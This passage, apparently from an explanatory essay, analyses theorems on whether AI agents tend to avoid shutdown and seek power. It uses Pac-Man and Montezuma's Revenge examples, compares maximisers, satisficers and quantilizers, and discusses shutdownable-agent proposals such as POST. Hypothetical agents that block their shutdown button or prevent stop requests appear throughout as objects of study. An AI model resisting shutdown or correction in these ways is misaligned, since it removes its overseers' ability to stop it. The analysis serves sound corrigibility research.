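| 5 | 10 | 0 | 6 | stay alive |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 8 | stay alive |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 4 | ghost |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 7 | stay alive |

Three of the six arrangements favour death and three favour survival, but this split depends on the starting values. If the middle value is 7 instead of 5, a ghost worth 7 beats staying alive, which is then worth 6 or 4, so four of the six arrangements favour death. If the middle value is 3, four favour survival. Neither tendency holds in every orbit.

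Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains this kind of case by distinguishing "easy to please" agents from "hard to please" ones. An easy-to-please agent finds most outcomes nearly as good as the best one, so it mainly wants to avoid the worst. A hard-to-please agent finds most outcomes nearly as bad as the worst, so it wants the best chance of getting its favourite. A middle value of 7 makes Pac-Man easier to please, and he prefers the certainty of the ghost to a gamble that might give him the ending worth 0.

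Tarsney proves a limit on ranking options by how much power they give. Suppose there are three outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other two equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 3/5 and leaves the others at 1/5 each. If an agent gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the other two a utility of 1, the first option is worth 1 to it and the second 4/5. If it gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the other two 0, the options are worth 1/2 and 3/5. Which option more agents prefer depends on which kind of agent is more common, and symmetry between the outcomes doesn't determine that.

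Partial control falls between the two Pac-Man cases. Suppose Pac-Man can aim for either fruit but gets the other one 1% of the time. B still contains no copy of A, because none of its lotteries is certain. But he still survives in four of the six arrangements of the utilities 10, 5 and 0, because aiming for a fruit with utility 10 gives an expected utility of at least 9.9. This tendency reverses only if the middle utility is above 9.9. Any chance of a slip therefore breaks the theorem's exact condition, but it changes the behaviour the theorem describes only in a narrow band of cases.

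Even when B contains a copy of A, extra options inside B don't always make the tendency stronger. In an example from Tarsney, going up gives the agent outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down gives it a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower ones, so going down offers a copy of the upper lottery plus one more. A maximiser goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and down if it prefers outcome 2. The extra lottery doesn't strengthen the tendency to go down, because the only agents that choose it would have gone down without it.

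### What the theorem still assumes

The proof doesn't use states, time steps or rewards, so the environment needn't be a Markov decision process. The agent needn't choose optimally or see everything. A partial view can still matter because it affects which lotteries are available. If Pac-Man can't see which fruit is behind which door, every way of staying alive may give the same lottery, and then B contains no copy of A.

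The theorem still requires the match between A and part of B, and C must stay the same. Both conditions depend on what we count as a separate outcome. Suppose four ghosts are within Pac-Man's reach and his utility function distinguishes between them. There are then four ways to die and two fruits, so A contains two copies of B. By the same theorem, in every orbit at least twice as many utility functions favour dying as favour surviving.

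Thorstad bases an objection on this dependence. He replaces the shutdown state in the two-room example with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between freely but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of what each room offers, so the 2021 theorem implies that most variants of any reward function favour going there. Thorstad argues that this presents defenders of the theorem with a dilemma. If agents would tend to enter Dreamland, their tendency to avoid shutdown is easy to fix. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that the states in Dreamland are all much the same, we can learn little from counting states about whether it would avoid an ordinary shutdown state.

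The general theorem can accommodate the second answer if we restrict the parameters to utility functions that give every state in Dreamland the same value. If we swap the value of one of these states with that of a state in a room, the values in Dreamland are no longer all equal, so the swap isn't admissible and the theorem no longer favours Dreamland. But the theorem doesn't determine which outcomes the agent will treat alike. To conclude that an agent will tend to avoid shutdown, we need a reason to think that its possible goals distinguish between the many things it could do by staying on. That is easier to argue for a system that people direct to many different tasks than for one whose possible goals are all much alike.

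## Maximisers, Boltzmann-rational agents, satisficers and quantilizers compared

In Proposition A.11, Turner and Tadepalli apply the expected-utility result to seven decision procedures: two versions of the maximiser, a minimiser, an agent that samples a few options and takes the best, a Boltzmann-rational agent, a satisficer and a quantilizer. The result guarantees the same ratio for all seven, but they can behave very differently, for example when choosing among Pac-Man's three endings with utilities 10, 5 and 0.

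These procedures distinguish the endings only by their utilities, so Pac-Man's chance of dying depends only on the utility assigned to the ghost. That utility is 10 in two of the six arrangements, 5 in two and 0 in two. An arrangement favours the ghost if the chance of dying is above 1/2, favours survival if it is below 1/2, and is a tie if it equals 1/2.

### Maximisers, minimisers and the best of a few draws

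The two versions of the maximiser differ only in how they treat ties. One scores a set of options 1 if it contains a best option and 0 otherwise, so A and B can both score 1. The other picks at random among the best options. If all three endings are worth 10, A and B tie under the first version, while the second favours B because two of the three best endings are fruits. If the endings are worth 10, 5 and 0, there are no ties, and both versions give the four-to-two split in favour of B.

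The minimiser picks the ending with the lowest utility. It goes to the ghost only when the ghost is worth 0, so it also favours survival four to two. Minimising u is the same as maximising −u, and the orbit-level tendency holds for every utility function, including −u. If a programmer put the wrong sign on an agent's utility function, the agent would do the opposite of what the programmer wanted but would still tend to stay alive.

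The next procedure draws k options at random, with replacement, and takes the best one it has drawn. This is a simple model of a planner that thinks of only a few plans. It ends with the best ending unless none of the k draws finds it, which gives these probabilities:

- best ending: 1 − (2/3)^k
- middle ending: (2/3)^k − (1/3)^k
- worst ending: (1/3)^k

With one draw, Pac-Man picks at random and dies with probability 1/3 whatever the ghost's utility, so survival is more likely in all six arrangements. With two draws, he dies with probability 5/9, 3/9 or 1/9 when the ghost is the best, middle or worst ending. Survival is then more likely in four arrangements and death in two, and this remains true for any larger k. Only the ranking of the endings matters, so the same holds for any three different utilities.

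### Boltzmann-rational agents

A Boltzmann-rational agent picks each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected utility divided by a temperature T:

probability of x = e^(x·u/T) / (sum of e^(c·u/T) over all options c)

At a low temperature, a Boltzmann-rational agent nearly always takes the best option, and at a high temperature it picks almost at random. At T = 1, Pac-Man dies with probability 0.993 if the ghost is worth 10, 0.007 if it is worth 5, and 0.00005 if it is worth 0. He therefore probably survives under four of the six ways of assigning the rewards, and the maximiser also survives under four.

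The two arrangements that favour the ghost do so only at temperatures below about 10.4. If the ghost is worth 10, it is more likely than the two fruits together only if e^(10/T) > e^(5/T) + 1. Writing x for e^(5/T), this becomes x² > x + 1, which holds when x is above the golden ratio, about 1.618. So T must be below 5/ln(1.618), or about 10.4. Above that temperature, all six arrangements favour survival.

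At T = 20, Pac-Man usually survives, although the agent has not come to value survival. A ghost worth 10 is still the most likely single ending, with a probability of 0.42, but the other two endings share the remaining 0.58. As the temperature rises further, all three probabilities approach 1/3, so the probability of B approaches 2/3 because it has two endings.

The critical temperature depends on the scale of the utilities. It is about 104 for utilities of 100, 50 and 0, and about 10.4 for 10, 5 and 0. An agent at T = 20 therefore splits four to two on the first set and six to none on the second. At any temperature, some orbits still split four to two.

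### Satisficers

A satisficer picks at random among the options whose expected utility is at least some threshold t. The probability that it picks from a set X is

(number of options in X worth at least t) / (number of options in C worth at least t)

If no option reaches the threshold, Turner and Tadepalli set the value to 0 for every set, so A and B tie.

With a threshold of 3, the endings worth 10 and 5 are both good enough. If the ghost is one of them, Pac-Man chooses at random between the ghost and one fruit, so he dies with probability 1/2. If the ghost is worth 0, he always survives. Of the six ways to assign the values, two make survival more likely than death and four make them equally likely.

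Turner and Tadepalli wrote in the caption to their table, which covers this example, that two thirds of the arrangements strictly favour B under all four procedures. This is a mistake for the satisficer, where the table shows two arrangements that strictly favour B and four ties. Their proposition is still correct, because it requires only that at least twice as many arrangements strictly favour B as strictly favour A, and here two favour B and none favour A.

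The counts change with the threshold. With a threshold of 7, only the ending worth 10 is good enough, so the satisficer behaves like a maximiser and four of the six arrangements favour survival. With a threshold of 0, every ending is good enough, so the satisficer picks at random and all six arrangements favour survival.

The theorem shows that satisficing doesn't make an agent more willing to shut down. People hoped it would be safer because an agent told to make as many paperclips as possible always has a reason to take over one more factory, while an agent told to make at least a hundred can stop. But suppose the possible endings are 999 fruits and one ghost, which stands for shutdown, and a satisficer finds 500 of them good enough, including the ghost. If it picks among those at random, it shuts down with probability 1/500, because the other 499 all require staying alive.

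The hope that satisficers will avoid extreme actions concerns which option the agent picks within B. If ten of a thousand ways to make a hundred paperclips involve taking over a factory, a satisficer that picks one of the thousand at random would take over a factory 1% of the time. A maximiser would do so whenever that produced the most paperclips. The theorem compares A with B as a whole, so it neither supports nor undermines this advantage of satisficers.

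The result also depends on the random choice among acceptable options. Suppose the satisficer instead shuts down whenever shutdown meets its threshold. With a threshold of 3, Pac-Man goes to the ghost whenever the ghost is worth 10 or 5, so four arrangements favour the ghost and two favour survival. The rule is no longer EU-determined, because it treats the ghost differently from a fruit with the same utility. It is hard to get work out of such an agent, because it quits at once unless early shutdown falls below the threshold, and then it has a reason to avoid early shutdown.

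### Quantilizers

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution P, which gives each option a probability before the agent looks at its utility. It ranks the options by expected utility and samples from the top fraction q of P. If q is 0.1, it samples from the highest-ranked options that together make up 10% of the base probability.

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to maximisers while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Taylor's abstract, quoted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a maximiser that has to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Because the utility function leaves out something the operators care about, the option it ranks highest may be a disaster.

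Turner and Tadepalli give a closed formula. Let M be the lowest utility level such that options worth more than M have a total base probability of at most q. Then:

- an option worth more than M gets probability P(x)/q
- options worth exactly M share what is left, in proportion to their base probabilities
- all other options get 0

A quantilizer therefore makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If actions drawn from the base distribution crash the market one time in a thousand, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 crashes it at most one time in a hundred, even if its utility function rewards crashes.

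The proof in Proposition A.11 requires a uniform base, which in Pac-Man gives each ending a probability of 1/3. If the ghost is worth 10, the quantilizer chooses it with probability 1 when q is at most 1/3 and 1/(3q) when q is larger. This probability is above 1/2 when q is below 2/3, so the quantilizer favours survival in four of the six arrangements and the ghost in the other two. At exactly 2/3, it picks at random between the two best endings, which matches the satisficer with a threshold of 3. Above 2/3, it favours survival in all six arrangements.

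The table gives Pac-Man's chance of dying under some of these procedures:

| Procedure | Ghost worth 10 | Ghost worth 5 | Ghost worth 0 | Favour survival / tie / favour ghost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 / 0 / 2 |
| Minimiser | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 / 0 / 2 |
| Best of two draws | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 4 / 0 / 2 |
| Boltzmann, T = 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 | 4 / 0 / 2 |
| Boltzmann, T = 20 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 6 / 0 / 0 |
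| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 / 4 / 0 |
| Quantilizer, uniform base, q = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 4 / 0 / 2 |
| Quantilizer, uniform base, q = 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 6 / 0 / 0 |

In every row, the three probabilities average 1/3, the limit set by the symmetry between the endings. If we drew an arrangement at random, a perfect maximiser would be exactly as likely to die as an agent that ignores its utilities. The procedures differ in how much the utility function affects the outcome. It fully determines the outcome for a maximiser but has little effect for a Boltzmann-rational agent at a high temperature.

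### When the base favours the ghost

A uniform base over endings doesn't make a quantilizer safe. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten one, which works only if most of the apples are good. A uniform base gives equal weight to every ending the agent can reach, so if most endings require staying alive, most of the weight falls on those endings. Proposition A.11 therefore covers quantilizers whose base already leans towards B, and leaves out bases that an operator might choose because they lean towards A.

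Suppose the base comes from watching a clumsy player, who runs into the ghost 90% of the time and gets each fruit 5% of the time. These are Pac-Man's chances of dying for three values of q:

| q | Ghost worth 10 | Ghost worth 5 | Ghost worth 0 | Favour survival / tie / favour ghost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 / 0 / 6 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2 / 0 / 4 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 / 0 / 2 |

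The quantilizer's behaviour changes at q = 0.2 and q = 0.1. The two fruits have a total base probability of 0.1, so the quantilizer picks a fruit with probability at most 0.1/q. Above q = 0.2, this is less than 1/2, and no utility function can make the agent favour survival. Between 0.1 and 0.2, the agent favours survival only if both fruits are better than the ghost. Below 0.1, one fruit better than the ghost is enough, and the usual tendency to favour survival returns.

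p(X | u) can change when we permute the options and the utilities together. If we swap the ghost with the cherry in both, the cherry gets the ghost's utility but not the ghost's 90% base probability.

The values of q that stop a quantilizer from favouring survival also make it collect little fruit. Suppose the operator wants fruit, so that the ghost is worth 0, the cherry 10 and the apple 5. Copying the clumsy player earns 0.75 on average, while a quantilizer earns 3 at q = 0.25 and 10 at q = 0.05.

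Other procedures with a biased starting point behave similarly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes a Boltzmann optimiser with a starting distribution, which it returns unchanged when its optimising power is zero. As the power rises, the probability concentrates on the best option. If we multiply each exponential by the clumsy player's probability for that ending, all six arrangements favour the ghost at temperatures above about 3.8. Below about 1.7, four favour survival and two favour the ghost. An agent that draws k options from the clumsy player's distribution and takes the best favours the ghost in all six arrangements up to six draws. From fourteen draws on, it favours survival in four arrangements and the ghost in two. A base that favours A suppresses the tendency while the agent optimises weakly, but strong optimisation brings it back unless the base rules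 B out entirely.

Turner and Tadepalli conjectured that the result for quantilizers also holds for non-uniform bases that give every option in B at least as much probability as every option in A (Conjecture B.13). For Pac-Man's three endings, this condition is enough. A fruit that ranks above the ghost enters the top fraction first, and its share is at least as large as the ghost's because its base probability is. The ghost can therefore be more likely than the fruits only when it has the highest utility, and swapping its utility with either fruit's then makes the fruits more likely.

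As stated, however, the conjecture is false when the agent has options outside A and B. Suppose Pac-Man can go to the ghost, go to the cherry, or enter one of two tunnels. The ghost tunnel leads to the ghost or the apple with equal probability, and the cherry tunnel leads to the cherry or the apple. Let A be {ghost} and B be {cherry}. Swapping the ghost with the cherry exchanges the tunnels, so the set of options stays the same. Let the base probabilities be 10% for the ghost, 10% for the cherry, 10% for the ghost tunnel and 70% for the cherry tunnel, which meets the condition. With q = 0.15 and utilities of 10, 6 and 0, the quantilizer chooses as follows:

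| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Choice probabilities | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0 | ghost 2/3, cherry 1/3 | ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 6 | ghost 2/3, ghost tunnel 1/3 | ghost |
| 6 | 0 | 10 | ghost tunnel 2/3, ghost 1/3 | ghost |
| 6 | 10 | 0 | cherry 2/3, ghost 1/3 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 6 | cherry 2/3, cherry tunnel 1/3 | cherry |
| 0 | 6 | 10 | cherry tunnel 1 | tie |

Three arrangements favour the ghost and two favour the cherry. In the last row, the cherry tunnel has enough base probability to fill the top 15%, so the cherry gets no probability. The ghost tunnel has too little base probability to exclude the ghost in the same way. The proof for the uniform base requires only that options which trade places have equal base probabilities, so a corrected conjecture would have to include some condition of this kind for the options outside A and B.

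*Embedded Agency* leaves open where a trusted base distribution would come from. One natural source is a record of what people do.

### Imitating a demonstrator

At q = 1, a quantilizer ignores its utility function and samples from the base distribution. If that distribution comes from a record of someone's behaviour, the agent imitates that person. An agent that copies the clumsy player dies to the ghost 90% of the time in all six arrangements of the utilities. An imitator fails the same condition as the biased quantilizer because the probability of each ending stays the same when the utilities are rearranged.

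A pure imitator does not respond to stated goals, and it outperforms its demonstrator only by luck. In the example, it earns 0.75 for an operator who wants fruit, however clearly the operator says so. People use optimisation largely to get results that no demonstrator can show, and pure imitation lacks this advantage.

Imitation is an exception only if we take the utility function to be the targeting parameter. The demonstrations are a parameter too, and the imitator follows them closely. The record (90%, 5%, 5%) has three variants, with the 90% on the ghost, the cherry or the apple. An imitator favours the ghost under one variant and survival under the other two, so it is 2-fold retargetable with respect to its demonstrations. The operator is protected by knowing which records the agent will learn from. If they all come from players who accept shutdown, the swapped records are not admissible.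 If they come from people who work hard to stay alive, the imitator will copy that as well. Language models that learn from human text are a more complicated case, since they usually go through further training.

### Caring about how an outcome comes about

Another way out is to build an agent that cares about its means as well as its results. A 2024 theorem by Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on building agents that accept shutdown, shows how much this matters. Thornley makes six assumptions about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. It follows that the agent reliably tries to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and tries to cause the press if it prefers what it expects afterwards. One of the assumptions is that the agent doesn't mind manipulating the button as such, so it is indifferent between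 two histories that differ only in what it did to the button.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects this assumption for agents that care about human preferences. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that has picked up something unpleasant on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but when his owner tells him to drop it, he would rather drop it. Similarly, an agent could generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone asks it to.

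Suppose the player asks Pac-Man to go to the ghost, and Pac-Man subtracts a penalty from the utility of any fruit he takes instead. With a penalty of 6, he obeys when the ghost is worth 10 or 5, because the better fruit is then worth at most 4 to him, but he disobeys when the ghost is worth 0. Four of the six arrangements now favour the ghost and the other two survival. With a penalty above 10, all six favour the ghost.

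This agent isn't EU-determined if the only outcomes are the three endings, because the penalty applies to fruits and not to the ghost. We could instead count "cherry, against the player's request" as a separate outcome. Pac-Man is then an ordinary maximiser, and the theorem applies again if we allow every utility function over these finer outcomes. Some of those functions reward disobedience, and these are the variants in which he survives. The exception therefore depends on restricting the parameters, and someone has to make sure that the agent ends up with the right kind of utility function.

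Such an agent loses little usefulness, since it behaves like a maximiser until it receives a request. Writing the restriction correctly is harder. A fixed penalty fails if the differences in utility are large enough. With utilities of 100, 50 and 0 and a penalty of 11, survival is again better in four of the six ways of assigning the utilities. A penalty that applies only after a request also gives the agent a reason to prevent the request. If the ghost is worth 5 and the best fruit 10, Pac-Man gets 5 by complying, but he gets 9 if he can give up 1 to stop the player from asking. The agent must therefore also dislike preventing requests, and Thorstad includes this requirement in his definition of the problem.

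Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, doubts that developers can reliably train this attitude into an agent, because what counts as resisting shutdown depends on what people want. Avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resisting, but avoiding it by satisfying the user doesn't. Thorstad replies that developers would need to train this aversion only if the agent were otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop. He argues that an agent that sometimes does what we don't want is still far from one that would ignore an emphatic warning about a catastrophe.

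Thorstad also describes a way for an agent to accept shutdown without changing its attitude to button-pressing. A request to stop is evidence that something is going wrong, so a sensible agent should expect worse results from carrying on. This changes the lotteries it faces, because staying alive might now bring a chance of some terrible fourth outcome. In that case, no option in B is a relabelled copy of a guaranteed, quiet shutdown. A perfect maximiser can still shut down, but only if its utility function counts that outcome as bad and it believes that the person asking knows something it doesn't.

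### Choosing at random between short and long runs

Thornley's own proposal, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), is to give the agent incomplete preferences. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from the start of a run until shutdown. The agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always picks the first, and lacks a preference if it picks randomly, with some chance of choosing either.

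Suppose that both fruits take the same time to reach, while the ghost ends the game at once. A POST-agent first chooses at random between a short and a long run, and if the run is long, it takes the better fruit. If the two lengths are equally likely, Pac-Man dies with probability 1/2 whatever his utilities are, so all six arrangements of the utilities tie. If the short run has a 60% chance, he is more likely to die than survive in all six. Adding fruits doesn't change these probabilities, because the agent chooses among them only after settling on a long run. A maximiser with 999 fruits to choose from would die in only one arrangement in a thousand.

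No utility function can represent these choices. When the cherry is better than the apple, the agent has no preference between the ghost and either fruit. The ghost would therefore need the same utility as both fruits, which have different utilities. So the procedure isn't EU-determined. It uses utilities only to compare endings of the same length.

A common objection to incomplete preferences is that others can exploit them. Suppose an agent prefers a cherry to an apple but has no preference between either fruit and some third item. It might trade a cherry for the third item, then trade that for an apple, and end up with something worse than it started with. An agent that noticed this might complete its preferences to protect itself, and so lose the property its designers wanted. Thornley answers that the agent can make a plan and stick to it, for example by refusing any trade that leaves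 it with something worse than what it gave up earlier. Some philosophers consider this irrational because it lets the past affect present choices. Thornley replies that what matters for an engineer is whether we can train an agent to do it.

Tossing a coin is only part of the proposal, because a real agent can rarely choose the length of its run outright, and nearly all its actions leave some chance of each length. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, a POST-agent obeys a rule called Neutrality+. When two lotteries give positive probability to the same lengths, the agent compares them by adding up their expected utilities conditional on each length, ignoring how likely each length is.

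For example, suppose an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, with a 50% chance of early shutdown, or block it and reduce the chance to 1%. If it leaves the button alone, it earns 3 in a short run and 10 in a long one. Blocking the button reduces either payoff by 1. A maximiser of expected utility gets 6.5 from leaving the button alone and 8.93 from blocking it, so it blocks the button. An agent that follows Neutrality+ compares the totals, 3 + 10 = 13 and 2 + 9 = 11, and leaves the button alone.

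Developers can train this kind of behaviour by running the agent through the same situation many times, rewarding it less for choosing a length it has already chosen often, and preventing it from remembering its earlier choices. Without that memory it can't alternate deliberately, so its best strategy is to choose at random. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al.) reports the first test, which trained simple agents to collect coins in a gridworld, a small grid of squares that the agent moves around in.

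*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) moved on to neural networks and a language model, and tested them on situations they hadn't met in training. The grids contained a button that delayed shutdown. The neutrality score was 1 if the agent chose evenly between two episode lengths and 0 if it always chose the same one. The usefulness score was the share of the coins available in the chosen length that the agent collected. The neural networks scored about 0.75 on both. The language model, which answered multiple-choice questions about such grids, scored 1.0 on usefulness and 0.96 on neutrality. The neural networks were 11% or 18% more useful, depending on the training algorithm, than agents with an ordinary reward for collecting coins. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing lengths at random may have kept the networks from fitting the training grids too closely.

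This measure of usefulness leaves out the main drawback, which is the coin value an agent loses by not always choosing the longer run. In one of the grids, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or press the button and reach a coin worth 4. An agent that presses the button half the time has perfect usefulness, since it always gets the best coin for the length it has chosen. It collects 3 on average, while an agent that always presses collects 4. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of "useful", but doing well on that measure would require preferring the longer run. Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit. If the coin behind the button were worth 100, the agent would collect 51 on average instead of 100.

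Neutrality+ reduces this drawback, since an agent that can't directly choose how long it runs can still do its best for every length that might occur. But it won't give up anything just to run longer. If a fall down the stairs ended a delivery robot's run, the robot would have no reason to take a slower route just to avoid falling. It would be more careful if a fall left it running but damaged, because the damage would lower its earnings in runs of the same length.

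## Retargeting over actions, final observations and feature weights

In the Pac-Man examples, the targeting parameter assigns a number to each ending. A designer could instead assign numbers to the buttons an agent presses, or to the items it holds when the game stops, and the same counting argument can then support the opposite conclusion. Turner and Tadepalli analyze several such choices in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game in which the player explores a trap-filled temple and collects treasure.

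The player starts on a platform in a room that contains a key, and needs the key to leave. Turner and Tadepalli let the player move up, down, left or right, or jump. At the start, moving down takes the player down a ladder, moving left or right takes the player along the platform, and the up action does nothing.

Turner and Tadepalli's analysis of *Montezuma's Revenge* uses four kinds of item. According to Pixelated Arcade, a key opens one door of its own colour, a sword kills skulls and spiders, a torch lights dark rooms, and an amulet makes deadly creatures harmless for a short time. According to the game's manual, items stay in the player's inventory until used, and the inventory holds five. The game normally awards points for collecting items, opening doors and finishing the level. Turner and Tadepalli set this score aside and ask what agents tend to do when the rewards vary.

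### Rewards on the first action

Suppose the reward depends only on which button the agent presses first. The parameter is five numbers, one for each button, and a maximiser presses the button with the highest number. Let A be {down} and B the other four actions. As with the ghost and the two fruits, each action in B provides one swap with down, so the maximiser is 4-fold retargetable. If the five numbers are all different, down has the highest in 24 of their 120 arrangements, and one of the other buttons does in the remaining 96.

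This count doesn't depend on what the buttons do. Turner and Tadepalli consider a case where every first action except down is fatal. The ratio is still four to one against down, so the agent dies under most variants of any reward function with five different values. Yet the 2021 theorem implies that optimal agents in the same position tend to survive. Both results are correct because they concern different parameters. In the 2021 theorem, rewards are attached to the states the agent reaches, so four fatal buttons that lead to one "game over" state count as a single outcome.

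A small model shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose the game lasts four moves. Any first move except down leads to a "game over" screen that never changes. After down, each of the three remaining moves can take the agent to any of three rooms. The table assumes a maximiser whose parameter gives a different value to every item it covers:

| The parameter gives a value to | Ways to survive | Ways to die | Share of variants in which the agent survives |
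|---|---|---|---|
| The first action | 1 | 4 | 1/5 |
| The sequence of four actions | 125 | 500 | 1/5 |
| The final screen | 3 | 1 | 3/4 |
| The sequence of screens | 27 | 1 | 27/28 |

The second row counts the agent's button presses after it dies, although they do nothing. If we ignored them, there would be only 4 ways to die, compared with 125 ways to survive.

In this game, the sequence of actions determines the sequence of screens, so a utility function over actions can also express any preference about screens. The agent tends to die across all utility functions over action sequences. It tends to survive only if we restrict these to the ones that depend on the screens alone.

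Turner and Tadepalli list retargetability over actions among the cases in which their results are less concerning, and note that it is also less useful. Someone who rewards an agent for pressing particular buttons must already know which buttons are right, whereas someone who rewards a result can let the agent work out the steps, which is why people would want a capable agent. But those steps may include staying in operation. An agent that gets its whole reward for the first button press has no such reason to survive, so whether it does is a side effect.

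Gaining resources also affects the two kinds of retargetability differently. In an informal argument, Turner compares the end states reachable with $1,000 and two months with those reachable with $1,000,000 and two years. The second set should be much larger, and Turner speculates that optimal agents therefore tend to seek nearly all available resources. But a player with five items still has only five actions to choose from, so retargetability over first actions gives no reason to expect the agent to collect anything.

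### Rewards on the final screen

To study longer-term behaviour, Turner and Tadepalli consider reward functions that can give any number to any screen the agent sees at step 1,000. They divide the screens the agent can reach by then into B, those it can produce only by leaving the first room, and A, the rest. B is far larger because leaving gives access to other rooms and to many more combinations of points and items.

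Proposition C.4 states that a maximiser favours B over A with strength n, where n is the size of B divided by the size of A, rounded down. The game involves no chance, so the agent can bring about any reachable screen for certain. This means B contains n copies of A, and the result for expected utility applies. If A had 1,000 screens and B had 2.5 million, n would be 2,500. Turner and Tadepalli don't estimate the real numbers and conclude only that n is large.

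An agent that picks a final screen at random and then brings it about also tends to leave the room, whatever the reward function. An agent that presses buttons at random, by contrast, may never reach the key. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

The proposition is about the final screen, which doesn't always show whether the agent left. An agent could go through a door, come back and wait, and it would then see the same screen as an agent that had opened the door and stayed inside. That screen belongs to A, even though the first agent has been outside. A screen in B always means that the agent left, so the probability of leaving is at least the probability of B, and the probability of staying is at most the probability of A. Any reward function that makes staying more likely than leaving must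 therefore also favour A over B, and any that favours B makes leaving more likely. The n-to-1 ratio therefore also holds for leaving over staying, which is Corollary C.6.

The size of n depends on how finely we distinguish screens. Two screens that differ only in the position of a skull count as two outcomes, and some permitted reward functions give 10 for one and 0 for the other. Turner and Tadepalli point out that a typical reward function of this kind would look like random noise to a person. This matters because every swap between a screen in A and one in B has to produce an admissible parameter. If a designer would reward finishing in the first room but would never reward one arbitrary arrangement of skulls elsewhere, then most of the swaps are inadmissible, and we can infer little from a large n about the rewards that people would use.

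### Rewards on items

Designers usually write reward functions that are shorter than a list of values for every final observation. A featurized reward is a weighted sum of a few features, and the weights are the targeting parameter. Turner and Tadepalli use four features: the numbers of keys, swords, torches and amulets in the agent's inventory at the final step. If a sword is worth 5 and a key 2, an agent that finishes with just one sword and one key gets 7.

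Swapping two weights gives another reward function that somebody might plausibly choose. Someone who gives a sword a weight of 5 and a key a weight of 2 could as easily have done the reverse, so the admissibility requirement is much easier to accept here than it was for screens.

An agent that stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing. An agent that leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet, given enough time. Swapping the key's weight with that of each of the other three items gives three copies of the outcomes available by staying. Proposition C.9 then implies that a maximiser favours leaving by at least three to one. If the agent could finish with only one item and the weights were 4, 3, 2 and 1, the key would have the highest weight in 6 of the 24 arrangements, and the agent would leave in the other 18. The agent can also collect several items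 outside, but these extra options can't make staying more likely.

The number three depends on the list of features as well as on the game. If the designer also gave the game's jewels their own weight, and the agent could finish with only a jewel, the guarantee would rise to four to one. An amulet disappears from the inventory when its effect wears off, so an agent can finish with only an amulet if it picks one up shortly before the last step. If the agent couldn't time this, there would be two copies, and the guarantee would fall to two to one.

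### Positive and negative weights

Turner and Tadepalli state Proposition C.9 for all weights, but the conclusion of their derivation covers only positive ones. The last steps treat every final inventory except a single key as evidence that the agent has left. This is wrong for an empty inventory, because the agent can also finish with nothing if it never moves. The problem doesn't arise with positive weights, since an empty inventory is then never the best result, but an empty inventory is always best when all four weights are negative.

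A shorter argument does establish the claim for all weights. The maximiser in the paper chooses at random among the screens with the highest reward. Suppose that whenever the best reward is available both inside and outside the first room, most of the screens that give it are outside. Staying can then be more likely than leaving only if a single key is strictly better than anything the agent can get by leaving, so the key must have the highest weight, and that weight must be positive. If we swap the weights of the key and the sword, a single sword is worth more than anything in the first room, so the agent leaves. The same holds for the torch and the amulet. Each swap gives the highest weight to a different item, so the three swaps always produce different weights, and the maximiser is 3-fold retargetable.

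This argument depends on how the agent breaks ties. If it chooses the option that takes the least effort instead of a random screen, then with the weights −1, −2, −3 and −4 it stays in the first room in all 24 arrangements, and the proposition is false. Turner and Tadepalli make a related point about a reward of zero for every item. Swapping zeros changes nothing, so the orbit has only one member, and if a procedure stays in the room under that parameter, no permutation can make it leave. The result for all weights therefore still relies on the number of screens outside the room, even though most of them now get the same reward.

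### When the agent can hold several items

Turner and Tadepalli also consider an agent that gives each item a different positive weight and can explore only the first room and three rooms to its right. If it stays in the first room, it can finish with nothing or with a key. If it explores, it can also finish with a sword, or with a sword and a key. They argue that an agent that stays must value the key more than the sword, so swapping these two weights will make it leave.

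This situation never occurs for a maximiser, because a sword and a key together are worth more than a key alone whenever the sword has a positive weight. With weights of 5 and 2, the agent gets 7 by taking both, whichever item has the higher weight, and at most 5 by staying. No positive weights favour staying, so the retargetability condition holds vacuously. The swap would matter if the agent could carry only one item. The key would then be worth more than the sword in half of each orbit, and the theorem would guarantee only an even split. The swap could also matter for an agent that has learned to fetch the sword but not to bring back both items. Whether an agent learns this depends on the training process.

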